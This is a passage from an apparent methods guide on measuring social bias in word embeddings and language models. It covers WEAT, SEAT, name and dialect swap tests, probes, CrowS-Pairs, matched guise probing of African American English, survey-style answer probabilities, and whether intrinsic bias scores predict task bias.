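### How well embeddings match what people believe

A test for stereotypes is only useful if it detects stereotypes that people hold. To check this, Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, asked 247 people to rate identities such as "nurse", "thug" and "senator". The survey covered 57 identities and 17 dimensions, including gender, age, race, goodness and strength. They added three older surveys and compared the answers with 12 sets of static vectors, using several word lists and scoring methods. The average correlation between embeddings and surveys across all combinations was 0.32.

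That average includes some poor methods, but the choice of method mattered less than the choice of dimension. Embeddings captured beliefs about gender well and beliefs about race poorly, mostly because people in the survey rated the identities as differing more from one another in gender than in race. The correlation between how much the identities' ratings varied and how well the embeddings captured them was 0.91. Joseph and Morgan note that a list of heavily racialised identities with little gender content might have reversed the result.

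With the best method for each dimension, the embeddings put about 75% of comparisons between identities in the same order as the new survey. They almost always ordered extreme beliefs correctly, but did so much less often for moderate ones. On the scale for how likely someone is to be Black, the embeddings ranked "thug" and "criminal" perfectly but did badly on "liberal", and Joseph and Morgan could not explain why.

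Some methods still failed badly. For gender, replacing "he" and "she" with the labels from the survey's own scale lowered the correlation by about 0.5. No set of vectors was best on every dimension, and nine of the 12 gave the highest correlation on at least one.

Based on these results, embeddings are most reliable for detecting strong, widely shared stereotypes. The results give little support for using embeddings to make fine rankings of mild beliefs. Failing to find a racial association is also weaker evidence that none exists than failing to find a gender association, because the method misses more racial associations.

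### From words to sentences

WEAT suits static embeddings. In a transformer, a word's vector depends on its sentence, so the researcher has to choose a sentence first. May and colleagues used short templates with little content, such as "This is Katie" and "Katie is here". They took one vector per sentence, applied the WEAT formulas unchanged, and called the result the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT).

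They ran SEAT on seven models from that period. The older ones showed many of the expected stereotypes, while ELMo (a model from just before BERT) and BERT showed few. May and colleagues warned against concluding that the newer models were less biased. When they used single words, the test found no significant preference for flowers over insects in ELMo, GPT or BERT, with effect sizes of −0.03, 0.20 and 0.22, compared with 1.50 in GloVe. Because the test missed such an uncontroversial association in these models, its failure to find a racial one is weak evidence that none exists.

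Similar tests also gave very different results. The association of men with maths and women with the arts should be about as strong when science replaces maths. In BERT, the p-values were 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science. In GPT, they were 0.89 and 0.0001. May and colleagues suggest that their templates have more meaning than intended, and that each one interacts with the inserted word in its own way. Cosine may also be a poor measure of similarity in these models.

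Templates can also inflate statistical significance. Each name appears in eight sentences, and the permutation test counts each sentence as separate evidence. This may be why the sentence tests tended to give more significant results than the word tests, even though their effects were smaller.

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but used the hidden state of the inserted word instead of a vector for the whole sentence. Across six models, at least one of the two methods gave a significant effect in 93 cases. Of these, 34 appeared only in the word's hidden state, 24 only in the sentence vector, and 35 in both. A researcher using only one method would have missed at least a quarter of these cases.

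The two papers even report different results for the same test on the same model. In the test for the stereotype that Black women are angry, using names alone rather than in sentences, May and colleagues report an effect size of −0.32 for the large cased version of BERT, while Tan and Celis report 1.69. The most likely explanation is that they extracted the vectors differently. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) later found that SEAT behaved erratically when the templates contained more context, and concluded that it is not an effective measure for BERT.

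SEAT and its variants are now mostly of historical interest, but they show why test sentences should resemble the study's own material. A researcher studying interviews has little reason to test the model on "This is Katie" when they could use sentences from the interviews.

### Swapping group markers in real texts

A swap test starts from a sample of the study's texts. The researcher makes a copy of each one with the group marker changed, for example from "Greg" and "he" to "Emily" and "she". Both versions then go through the same model, layer, pooling rule and similarity measure as the main analysis. If the study scores each text by its cosine with a reference text r, the quantity to record is

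Δ = cos(swapped text, r) − cos(original text, r)

The mean of Δ shows whether the swap raises or lowers scores on average. Large changes in opposite directions can average out to zero, so the spread of Δ is also needed to show how much the scores of individual texts change.

Researchers learn more from the change in the score than from the similarity between the two versions. Even if a text and its swapped copy have a cosine of 0.98, the angle between them is about 11.5 degrees. If the original has a cosine of 0.50 with the reference, the copy could geometrically have anything from 0.32 to 0.66. Most real swaps will change the score far less, but researchers cannot tell how much from the 0.98 alone. The high cosines between AAE and SAE tweets in *The Dialect Tax* have the same limitation.

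Swapping any name for another will change the score a little, so the test needs a baseline. One baseline is the change from swapping names within a group, such as replacing "Emily" with "Anne". If that changes the score as much as replacing "Emily" with "Greg" does, the difference comes from the particular names and not from gender. Using many names per group, matched on frequency, prevents one unusual name from skewing the result.

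Real texts are harder to edit than templates. "Her" can become "his" or "him" depending on the grammar, and a text about a pregnancy may make no sense after its gendered words are swapped. Other clues to the speaker's group usually remain in the text, so the test may understate the model's response to the group as a whole. Dialect is the hardest marker to swap because a rewrite can change the meaning as well as the form. People who speak both dialects should check that the two versions mean the same thing.

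Emoji allow an unusually clean swap because many come in five skin tones. In *Digital Skin, Digital Bias*, Li, Meka and colleagues (2026) took the last token's hidden state for such emoji in small models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They compared versions of the same emoji by cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity). In most of the four models, the distance grew as the tones became more different.

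Li, Meka and colleagues then ran WEAT on 82 emoji of people in different roles, such as professions, with "good" and "bad" emoji as the attributes. For light against dark skin, the average effect sizes were 1.61 in Gemma, 1.22 in Llama, 1.66 in Qwen and −1.46 in Mistral. Each role has only one emoji per tone, so its effect size is +2 or −2 however small the gap is, assuming the population standard deviation was used, which fits the published figures. The averages therefore reflect only how many roles fell each way. The light version was closer to "good" in 74 of the 82 roles in Gemma, 66 in Llama, 75 in Qwen and 11 in Mistral. The direction is fairly consistent within each model, but the figures do not show how big the differences are.

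The direction also depended on the attributes. When Li, Meka and colleagues used the word lists from the original WEAT and all the skin-toned emoji, three of the four models reversed:

| Model | Light against dark, emoji attributes | Light against dark, word attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.61 | −0.30 |
| Llama | 1.22 | −0.47 |
| Mistral | −1.46 | 0.20 |
| Qwen | 1.66 | 0.24 |

A positive number means that light skin had the more favourable association. "Favourable" is a poor label for some of the word lists, which count male names as the favourable side and female names as the other. The light–dark difference was significant on 13% of the lists in Gemma and Mistral, and on 33% in Llama and Qwen. A classifier that Li, Meka and colleagues trained to recognise negative words contradicted the emoji-based result for Mistral, rating the dark-skinned emoji as more negative than the light-skinned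 ones.

Tokenisation may explain some of Mistral's behaviour, because its tokeniser uses five tokens for the dark skin tone and two for each of the others. All these vectors came from emoji without any text around them. Skin tone clearly affects the vectors, but finding out whether it affects a study of social media would take a swap test on real posts.

### Training a probe

A swap test covers only the markers that the researcher knows how to change. A probe can use anything in the embeddings that varies with the group, including dialect features that nobody has listed. The usual choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a text with embedding e comes from group 1:

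p(group 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e + b)))

Training sets the weights w and b. Embeddings have so many entries that even this simple model can memorise its training data. With 300 texts and 768 entries per embedding, some choice of weights will almost always classify every training text correctly, even if the group labels are random. Accuracy should therefore be measured only on texts held back from training.

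The researcher should divide the data by speaker, not by text. If one person's answers appear in both the training and test sets, the probe may succeed by recognising that person's habits or life story. The accuracy estimate is also imprecise when there are few speakers. For example, 60% accuracy on 100 held-out speakers, with one text each, has a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 70%.

The accuracy also needs a baseline. If 60% of the texts come from SAE speakers, always guessing SAE is right 60% of the time. A more demanding baseline is a probe that uses only the topic and length of each text. Suppose it reaches 80% and the probe on the embeddings reaches 82%. The embeddings then contain little information about the group beyond what its members talked about, which could differ because the interviewer asked them different questions. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels can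 catch mistakes, since the accuracy should fall to chance.

High accuracy is a reason to run a swap test on the cosine score, but it is not yet a finding of bias. As the previous section showed, a dialect may be perfectly decodable and still have no effect on that score. Low accuracy is also inconclusive, because a more flexible classifier might find a pattern that logistic regression misses.

### Comparing a model with a reference version

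Researchers often move to a newer version of a model, or tune one on their own texts, and need to know whether its associations have changed. The raw vectors of the two versions are not comparable, because training can rearrange the whole space. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, describe each sentence x by its similarity to a fixed list of anchor sentences:

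r(x) = [cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₘ)]

The cosines compare averages of the final layer's hidden states. The anchors are 1,000 neutral sentences about social groups, and each version of the model computes its own embeddings of them. The tenth entry of r(x) is therefore the similarity to the tenth anchor in every version.

For each social group, Jeliński and colleagues compute a score B. It is the average distance from the group's sentences to a set of negative sentences, minus their average distance to a set of positive ones. The distances are Euclidean distances between the lists r(x). The change between versions is

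ΔB = B(new version) − B(reference version)

A negative value means that the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

To test whether ΔB tracks behaviour, Jeliński and colleagues tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on harmless text and on harmful text. They blended the two tuned versions in five proportions, giving seven versions of each model for each tuning method. The three models, two tuning methods and three benchmarks of biased output made 18 settings, and ΔB correlated significantly with the change in biased output in 15 of them. The correlation was strongest in Llama, at −0.84 on one benchmark (negative because ΔB falls as bias rises), and weakest in Gemma, at −0.04 in one setting.

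In a test on seven versions of Llama, ΔB separated the more biased versions from the others with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.78 for SEAT. Such a strong link is unusual, because bias scores computed on vectors often predict bias in later results poorly. The test's design probably helped, since all seven versions are blends of the same two, and the results mostly reflect one large contrast between harmless and deliberately harmful training. Ordinary changes between releases may be much harder to detect.

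The method takes about three minutes per model on a single graphics processor, so it is a quick check to run before switching versions. But it measures only the change in bias between versions, so if the reference version is biased, a new version with a ΔB of zero may be just as biased.

### What a null result permits one to say

Researchers disagree about what it means when a test finds no bias. May and colleagues hold that WEAT and SEAT can detect bias but not its absence, and Tan and Celis are equally cautious about their own version. But *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018), which generates the word lists automatically, treats a null result as evidence that bias is absent. Both positions make sense, because a null result is stronger evidence when the test was more likely to detect a real bias.

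Suppose a researcher considers a bias as likely as not, and the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the test detects a real bias 80% of the time, a null result lowers the probability of bias from 50% to 17%. If it detects a real bias only 20% of the time, a null result lowers the probability to 46%.

Researchers seldom know a test's detection rate, but they can run the test on an association that is certainly there, such as flowers with pleasant words. If the test misses that association, as it did in BERT, then finding no bias about race or gender is little evidence that there is none. Researchers can also repeat a test with different words. Joseph and Morgan examined an embedding that other researchers had debiased for gender. Its gender direction had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's beliefs about the occupations on the debiasing researchers' list, but 0.4 with beliefs about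 the wider set of identities in Joseph and Morgan's survey.

A swap test allows the most precise statement, because its result is in the same units as the study's score. Suppose changing men's names and pronouns to women's in 400 interviews changes the average similarity score by 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.004. The researcher can then write that, with this model and pooling rule, the swap probably changed the average score by no more than 0.004 in either direction. A p-value above 0.05 would not support that claim by itself, since a study with a small sample can miss a large effect. The claim covers only the names and pronouns that the researcher swapped. Dialect could still affect the scores, or the scores could be less accurate for women than for men.

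## Testing token probabilities for bias

Two texts can have similar vectors and still lead a model to assign different next-word probabilities, so a study that uses surprisals or answer probabilities needs to test those probabilities directly. These tests all compare two probabilities, and most of the effort goes into ruling out explanations other than bias, such as one word being more common than the other. The tests are designed to find associations, so researchers need the study's own data to check whether surprisal fits some groups' reading better than others', and only that data can show it.

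### Two words in one slot

The simplest test compares two group words in the same position. Suppose that after "The programmer said that", a model gives "he" a probability of 0.19 and "she" a probability of 0.07. The log-odds are log(0.19 / 0.07), or about 1.0, so "he" is 2.7 times as likely. But "he" may be the likelier word in most sentences. After "The person said that", the probabilities might be 0.20 and 0.11, which gives log-odds of 0.6. Subtracting this baseline leaves the part that "programmer" adds:

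corrected log-odds = log-odds in context − baseline log-odds = 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4

Since exp(0.4) is about 1.5, "programmer" multiplies the odds of "he" by about 1.5.

*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* introduced this correction for BERT, which can fill a blank anywhere in a sentence. The paper blanks out the pronoun in "he is a programmer" to get the pronoun's probability in context, then blanks out the occupation as well to get the baseline. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) uses the same correction to study gender and personality traits. A decoder reads only from left to right, so *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) cuts the sentence off before the word of interest and puts a neutral word, such as "person" in the example above, where BERT would have the second blank.

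The result depends on the neutral word. If "worker" had a baseline of 0.8, the bias for "programmer" would shrink from 0.4 to 0.2. Comparing two occupations avoids this dependence because the baseline cancels. If the log-odds are 1.0 for "programmer" and −1.5 for "nurse", the difference is 2.5 whatever the baseline. A corrected value of zero means only that the occupation does not change the odds, and the model may still not match the workforce.

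On BERT, the corrected score detected five associations from the original WEAT at p < 0.01, including flowers with pleasant words and men with careers. WEAT on BERT's vectors detected none of them. The comparison is not quite fair, because the probability test used words such as "black" and "he" in place of names and got its p-values by shuffling the attribute words. For race, WEAT had a larger effect size (1.00 against 0.89) but a worse p-value.

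The baseline may also leave some of the general preference for "he" in place. After correction, 80% of a list of positive traits leaned male in BERT, but so did 79% of the negative traits and 84% of job skills. A pattern this uniform is hard to explain as a stereotype. A sentence with two blanks is probably so unlike ordinary text that it makes a poor baseline, and filling the second blank with almost any real word favors "he". Comparing traits with one another is therefore safer than comparing each trait's score with zero.

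### Two whole sentences

Many stereotypes take a whole sentence to express. CrowS-Pairs, which Nangia and colleagues published in 2020, has 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention. One pair describes the only seniors at a waterpark and the only teenagers at a waterpark. Strazda and Spanakis (2025), in *Dutch CrowS-Pairs*, explain how to score such pairs with BERT and similar models, which do not assign a probability to a whole sentence directly. The procedure hides the words that both sentences share, one at a time, and adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden words:

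score(S) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | all the other words in S)

Here uᵢ is the i-th shared word. The group word stays visible and its own probability is not included in the sum, so a sentence with "teenagers" doesn't score higher just because that word is more common than "seniors". The model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher. A score of 50 means no overall preference.

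A decoder does assign a probability to a whole sentence, one word at a time:

log P(S) = Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Words before the group word have the same probability in both sentences, so they cancel out. But the group word's own probability now counts, which again favors common words. Researchers can leave that probability out, but then only the words after the group word contribute, and sentences that end with the group word can't be compared.

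StereoSet, another widely used test, takes a sentence with a blank and offers a stereotyped word, a counter-stereotyped word and an unrelated word to fill it. The unrelated word serves as a check that the model makes use of the sentence. The score is again the share of items in which the stereotyped version wins, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, uses a graded score instead:

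score = exp(ℓ⁺) / (exp(ℓ⁺) + exp(ℓ⁻))

ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the average log-probabilities per token of the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions. If they are −2.0 and −2.2, the score is 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.111), or about 0.55, a slight lean towards the stereotype.

Averaging log-probabilities per token makes the score depend on sentence length. Suppose both versions have ten tokens and the whole difference comes from one word, whose log-probability is 2.0 higher in the stereotyped version. The averages then differ by 0.2 and the score is 0.55. If both versions had 20 tokens, the same word would give a score of only 0.52. Summing the log-probabilities gives 0.88 in both cases, but sums favour whichever version has fewer tokens, so both scores are worth reporting.

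The test sentences are often faulty. When Strazda and Spanakis adapted CrowS-Pairs to Dutch, they removed 45 pairs and repaired others. Some pairs changed both the group and the claim about it, such as a claim that women can't drive paired with a claim that men can. Others compared groups of different kinds, such as poor people and white people, so a preference could reflect either wealth or race.

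Sampling error can also explain small departures from 50. Strazda and Spanakis report scores of 54.8 for two Dutch models and 52.4 for multilingual BERT on their 1,463 pairs. If the pairs are independent, a model with no preference would score within 2.6 points of 50 in 95% of such samples, so multilingual BERT's score is compatible with no bias. The margin is far wider for single categories, reaching 13 points for the 58 pairs about disability. On those pairs, RobBERT's score of 81 is well outside the margin and multilingual BERT's score of 53 is within it.

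### Predicting traits from a dialect

CrowS-Pairs sentences name the social group explicitly. People in interviews seldom name their group, but their dialect may be visible in nearly every sentence. Sociolinguists study reactions to dialect with the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' traits. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* and called the result matched guise probing.

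They put a tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of each trait as the next word. For pairs of tweets with the same meaning, the association of a trait x with AAE is

q(x) = average over pairs of log [ P(x | AAE text) / P(x | SAE text) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.0012 after the AAE version and 0.0008 after the SAE version, the log ratio is log 1.5, or about 0.4. The score needs no separate baseline, because the general frequency of "lazy" affects both probabilities and cancels.

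Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations. They also used unpaired tweets in the two dialects, averaging the probabilities for each dialect before taking the log ratio. Unpaired tweets are closer to real data, where topic varies with dialect, but a difference in their probabilities could come from the topic. Paired and unpaired tweets gave similar overall results.

The study covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The models' rankings agreed better with a 1933 survey of Americans' stereotypes about African Americans than with any of the later surveys. When the prompts named a person's race instead of quoting a tweet, the adjectives were much more favourable.

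Training on human feedback widened this difference. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives linked to the word "Black" rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback. For AAE tweets, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that was not statistically significant. A researcher who tests a model only with the words "Black" and "white" could therefore find no bias and still get biased scores from transcripts.

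A low q for a single word can have an innocent explanation. The average q for occupations was −0.046, so a typical job title was about 4.5% less likely after AAE. Hofmann and colleagues interpret this as a reluctance to match AAE speakers with any job. But as *The Dialect Tax* reports, models are generally less certain what comes next in AAE texts, and a more spread-out distribution leaves less probability for every expected word. To measure how strong a stereotype is, Hofmann and colleagues compare groups of words instead:

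δ = average q of the stereotypical adjectives − average q of the other adjectives

A drop that affects all the adjectives equally cancels out in this difference. A general drop also would not by itself explain the pattern across occupations, since it would not favour some jobs over others. Jobs more strongly linked to African American English (AAE) tended to have lower prestige, although the strength of the link explained only 19% of the variation in prestige.

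Hofmann and colleagues also had the models judge hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. They adjusted the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted" for how likely each word was without the tweet, and counted the word with the higher adjusted probability as the verdict. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases with tweets in African American English and 62.1% of cases with tweets in Standardized American English. Checks with Appalachian English and with noisy text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the stereotypes.

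Newer models show effects in the same direction, but of varying size. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, they rated SAE tweets more favourably, but most gaps were small to moderate. Articulation had one of the largest gaps, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the paired differences, and incoherence and lack of sophistication also had large gaps. These traits partly describe a tweet's language, so gaps in them are weaker evidence of a stereotype about its author than a gap in laziness would be.

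The gaps grew when a prompt contained both versions of a tweet, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. Researchers can avoid this increase by scoring each participant's text in a separate prompt.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often increased the bias in these side-by-side comparisons, and they see this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But both results could be true, because Hofmann and colleagues replaced the tweet with a racial label, while Kondapally and colleagues kept the tweet and added the name of its dialect.

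The size and even the direction of the bias can depend on the question. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) compared housing-related adjectives in ten open models. AAE and Nigerian Pidgin drew more negative adjectives than SAE in all ten. Nigerian Standard English did better than SAE in prompts about screening tenants, but worse in those about closer relationships, such as roommates. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and two native speakers checked them. All three studies take their paired AAE texts from the same collection of tweets, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the models treat interviews or essays.

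Researchers could easily mistake this bias for a finding about people. If a psychologist uses the probability of "intelligent" after each interview excerpt to measure how capable the speaker seems, a lower average for Black participants might reflect only how the model responds to AAE. Rewriting a sample of the excerpts in another dialect would show how much the scores change.

### Telling a bias from noise

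As with name swaps, a gap between two versions of a text means little without a baseline. Strazda and Spanakis, for example, use translated and adapted sentences to rank English models as the most biased and Dutch models as the least. They do not measure how much the scores would change if the sentences were reworded within one language.

Kumar made that comparison with 362 English items: 200 from StereoSet, 125 from the question set BBQ, and 37 new ones. Kumar machine-translated them into seven other languages and scored all eight versions with ten open models of similar size, then checked the gaps between English and the other languages in three ways.

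The noise floor is the gap that appears when the language stays the same. Kumar reworded the English items by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and recorded how far each model's average score moved. The typical gap was 0.008. Most of it reflects chance in which items are in the test, because the expected size of an average change when nothing has really changed is

σ √(2 / (πn))

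where σ is the standard deviation of the changes in single items and n is the number of items. With a σ of 0.20 and 360 items, this gives 0.008.

A permutation test then checks whether a gap could be due to chance. For each item, Kumar subtracted the English score from the translated score. If the language made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the test flips the signs at random 20,000 times and counts how often the average change is at least as large as the observed one.

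To find out what the test could detect, Kumar added artificial shifts to the reworded English scores. The test found a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, a shift of 0.04 in 70% and a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. It raised no false alarms in 34,800 checks of unshifted scores.

The average English score was 0.536. All 70 averages for the other languages, one per model and language, were lower:

| Language | Average drop below English | Models out of ten with a reliable drop |
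|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.007 | 0 |
| French | 0.017 | 1 |
| Chinese | 0.019 | 3 |
| Arabic | 0.020 | 5 |
| Korean | 0.026 | 5 |
| Swahili | 0.029 | 6 |
| Hindi | 0.030 | 8 |

After correction for 70 tests, 28 drops remained statistically significant, but none of the 30 comparisons with reworded English did. The 28 are not independent, since all ten models were tested on the same translations. When Kumar averaged over the models and compared the languages item by item, the drop clearly exceeded the effect of rewording the English for Hindi, Korean and Swahili, narrowly exceeded it for Arabic, Chinese and French, and did not exceed it for Spanish.

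It would be natural to conclude that the models are fairer in Hindi, but the scores of single items do not support this. An item's English score had a correlation of 0.48 with its score after rewording and only 0.23 with its score after translation. Restricting the comparison to faithful translations raised the second figure only to 0.27. Yet the translated scores were about as far from the neutral 0.5 as the English ones. (Hindi seemed to be an exception, but only because its longer sentences diluted the per-token averages.)

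The models still had strong preferences, but on different items, and more of them cancelled out in the average. For example, if two items both score 0.65 in English but score 0.35 and 0.65 in Hindi, the Hindi average is a neutral 0.50, although each preference is as strong as before.

Unreliable scores probably don't explain the weak carry-over. When a language model reworded the items within the same language, old and new scores correlated at 0.84 for Hindi and 0.82 for Spanish. But those rewordings stayed close to the originals and kept the words that carry the contrast. Kumar also cannot tell whether the models have different associations in each language or whether translation changed what the items express.

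Coding errors can also hide a real difference. One release of StereoSet labels the counter-stereotyped answer 0, which is easy to read the wrong way round, and BBQ's answer order does not show which answer is the stereotyped one. When Kumar deliberately made these two labelling errors, the English average fell to 0.49 and none of the drops was reliable. Another error is to skip the first token of each answer, which may be the only one that differs. Researchers can catch the first two errors by reading a few items next to their labels, and the third by checking that versions starting with "He" and "She" get different scores.

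The same design works for dialects or genders. A researcher who rewrites 300 AAE excerpts in SAE can also have them reworded within AAE, and treat the second change as the noise floor for the first. The number of items needed to detect an average shift δ with 80% probability is roughly

n = 7.85 σ² / δ²

With Kumar's σ of 0.208, detecting a shift of 0.02 takes about 850 items, and detecting a shift of 0.04 takes about 210. These figures are for a single test, and running many tests at once requires more items.

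### Probabilities read from answer options

Social scientists also put multiple-choice questions to models, either to code a text or to estimate how a group would answer a survey. Instead of letting the model write, they can read the probabilities of the answer letters. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this for 1,498 questions from American opinion polls. They took the log-probability of each letter as the next token and turned these into an opinion distribution:

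share of option k = exp(lpₖ) / Σⱼ exp(lpⱼ)

If the log-probabilities of A, B and C are −1.0, −1.7 and −3.0, the letters have probabilities of 0.37, 0.18 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of about 61%, 30% and 8%. Santurkar and colleagues exclude the refusal option from this calculation and report it separately.

The division hides the letters' total probability, which is 60% here. If all three log-probabilities were lower by 3, the shares would be identical, but the total would be only 3% and the model would almost certainly write something else. Researchers should report the total alongside the shares.

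Santurkar and colleagues compared the answer distributions of nine models with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models without feedback training were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Models with feedback training moved towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, offer a simpler explanation for much of this. They put 25 census survey questions to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and found that every model favoured the option labelled A. This bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. GPT-2 seemed to represent a mostly female population when "male" and "female" were listed in one order, and reversing the order could reverse that conclusion. When they averaged over shuffled orders, models without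 instruction tuning gave nearly equal shares to all options, whatever the question.

A model that spreads its answers evenly will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose it gives 50% to each of two options, while one group splits 55 to 45 and another 80 to 20. On Santurkar and colleagues' similarity scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the model scores 0.95 with the first group and 0.70 with the second, though it has no information about either. The moderates and other groups that the untuned models seemed to represent were those with the most even answers. Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when the options were reordered, but reordering does not remove this effect. Instruction-tuned models' answers were less evenly spread, but even GPT-4's were closer to the census than to an equal split on only six of the 25 questions.

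The pull towards A can also create a difference between groups when a model codes texts. Suppose a codebook lists "supportive" as option A, and the model picks A whenever it is unsure. It is unsure about 30% of AAE transcripts and 10% of SAE transcripts, and codes half of the rest in each dialect as supportive. The study would report that 65% of AAE speakers and 55% of SAE speakers are supportive. With the options reversed, the figures would be 35% and 45%. Researchers can detect this problem by running a sample in both orders, and can also correct for a model's option preferences.

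Reading only the first token causes a different error. A chatbot may begin its answer with "Sure" or decline to answer, so the most likely letter may not match the answer it would write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most likely letter with the written answer on 414 opinion questions in six chat models. The two differed in 66% of cases in the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% in the largest. Refusals accounted for some mismatches, but many others involved no refusal. In the largest Llama 2 model, the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time when the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", compared with 32% when the prompt simply told the model to start with a letter.

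These models are old by now, and the mismatch may be smaller in current ones, since it was smaller in the larger Llama 2 models. Where it persists, it can look like a difference between groups. If a model tends to decline questions about texts that mention race, the first-token method will still produce a number for each of those texts, so the researcher will see a complete dataset even though one group's scores are mostly artefacts.

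Written answers also depend on the question format. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) asked seven open models about political issues in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of cases. The models wrote out both kinds of answer, so the first-token problem does not explain this gap. Three of the seven models scored the open-ended answers, and errors in that scoring may account for some of the gap, although the combined scores agreed well with human ratings (a correlation of 0.85).

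Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", while keeping the policy question the same. This reversed the model's position in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of open ones. Researchers who copy respondents' own words into their questions could therefore mistake a difference in vocabulary for a difference in opinion. Swapping demographic labels would probably not reveal this problem, because stating the user's race, gender, age and education in the prompt had little effect on the answers, while stating their political ideology had a large one.

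Researchers can check for bias directly by having the model write out its answers for a few hundred of the study's own texts and comparing these with its first-token choices, separately for each group. If the two disagree for 10% of one group's texts and 25% of another's, the letter probabilities are not measuring the same thing in both groups, even if their averages are similar.

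## Whether a model's bias score predicts bias in later results

Many models already have a published WEAT, StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs score. Choosing the model with the best score saves the time of testing, but it is a sound substitute only if the score predicts bias in the results of a later task. The published scores are intrinsic bias scores, computed on the model's own vectors or probabilities. An extrinsic bias score measures bias in the task's results, for instance as the difference in a classifier's accuracy between biographies of women and of men.

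*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes the bias transfer hypothesis as the assumption that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on specific tasks. Much research takes this for granted. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) reviewed 36 papers, mostly on reducing gender bias, about a third of which reported only intrinsic scores.

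Researchers have tested this by correlating bias scores with measures of bias in later results, but their studies differ in what they compare. A correlation across different models shows whether a published score helps in choosing a model. A correlation across edited versions of one model shows whether lowering the score is associated with less bias in use. A correlation across occupations within one model shows only whether the model's bias on each occupation is in the same direction in both measures.

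### Early evidence against the hypothesis

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared intrinsic and application bias scores across hundreds of trained models. They trained static embeddings with word2vec and fastText, then raised or lowered the bias in them. They did this either by removing stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text, or by moving words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart in the finished vectors. They measured each version with WEAT, then trained a new system on a task, using the vectors unchanged as input.

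One task was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Its test set, WinoBias, has sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The extrinsic score was the gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) or in recall (the share of true cases it finds).

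No correlation held across tasks, languages and methods. For coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gaps for word2vec vectors but none for fastText vectors. For recall in English hate speech detection, the correlation was positive among embeddings with edited vectors and negative among those with edited training text. The Spanish results showed no reliable positive correlation for bias against women or migrants. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that WEAT should not be used to measure progress in debiasing, though they still consider it a good way to describe bias in human writing.

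In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) asked the same question about 19 transformers, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Their intrinsic scores included a form of WEAT for hidden states and the corrected log-odds described in the previous section. The extrinsic scores came from toxicity classifiers and from the sentiment and toxicity of text the models generated. They computed how much each score varied between groups, then correlated these variances across models.

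Of the 24 correlations for gender, race and religion, 11 were positive and 13 negative, and they ranged from −0.58 to 0.73. StereoSet scores predicted stereotypes in generated text no better, with no significant correlation in five comparisons. The samples were small, however. Only 12 of the models could be tested on text generation, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The study could easily have missed a modest relationship, but one that weak would not be enough to guide a researcher's choice of model.

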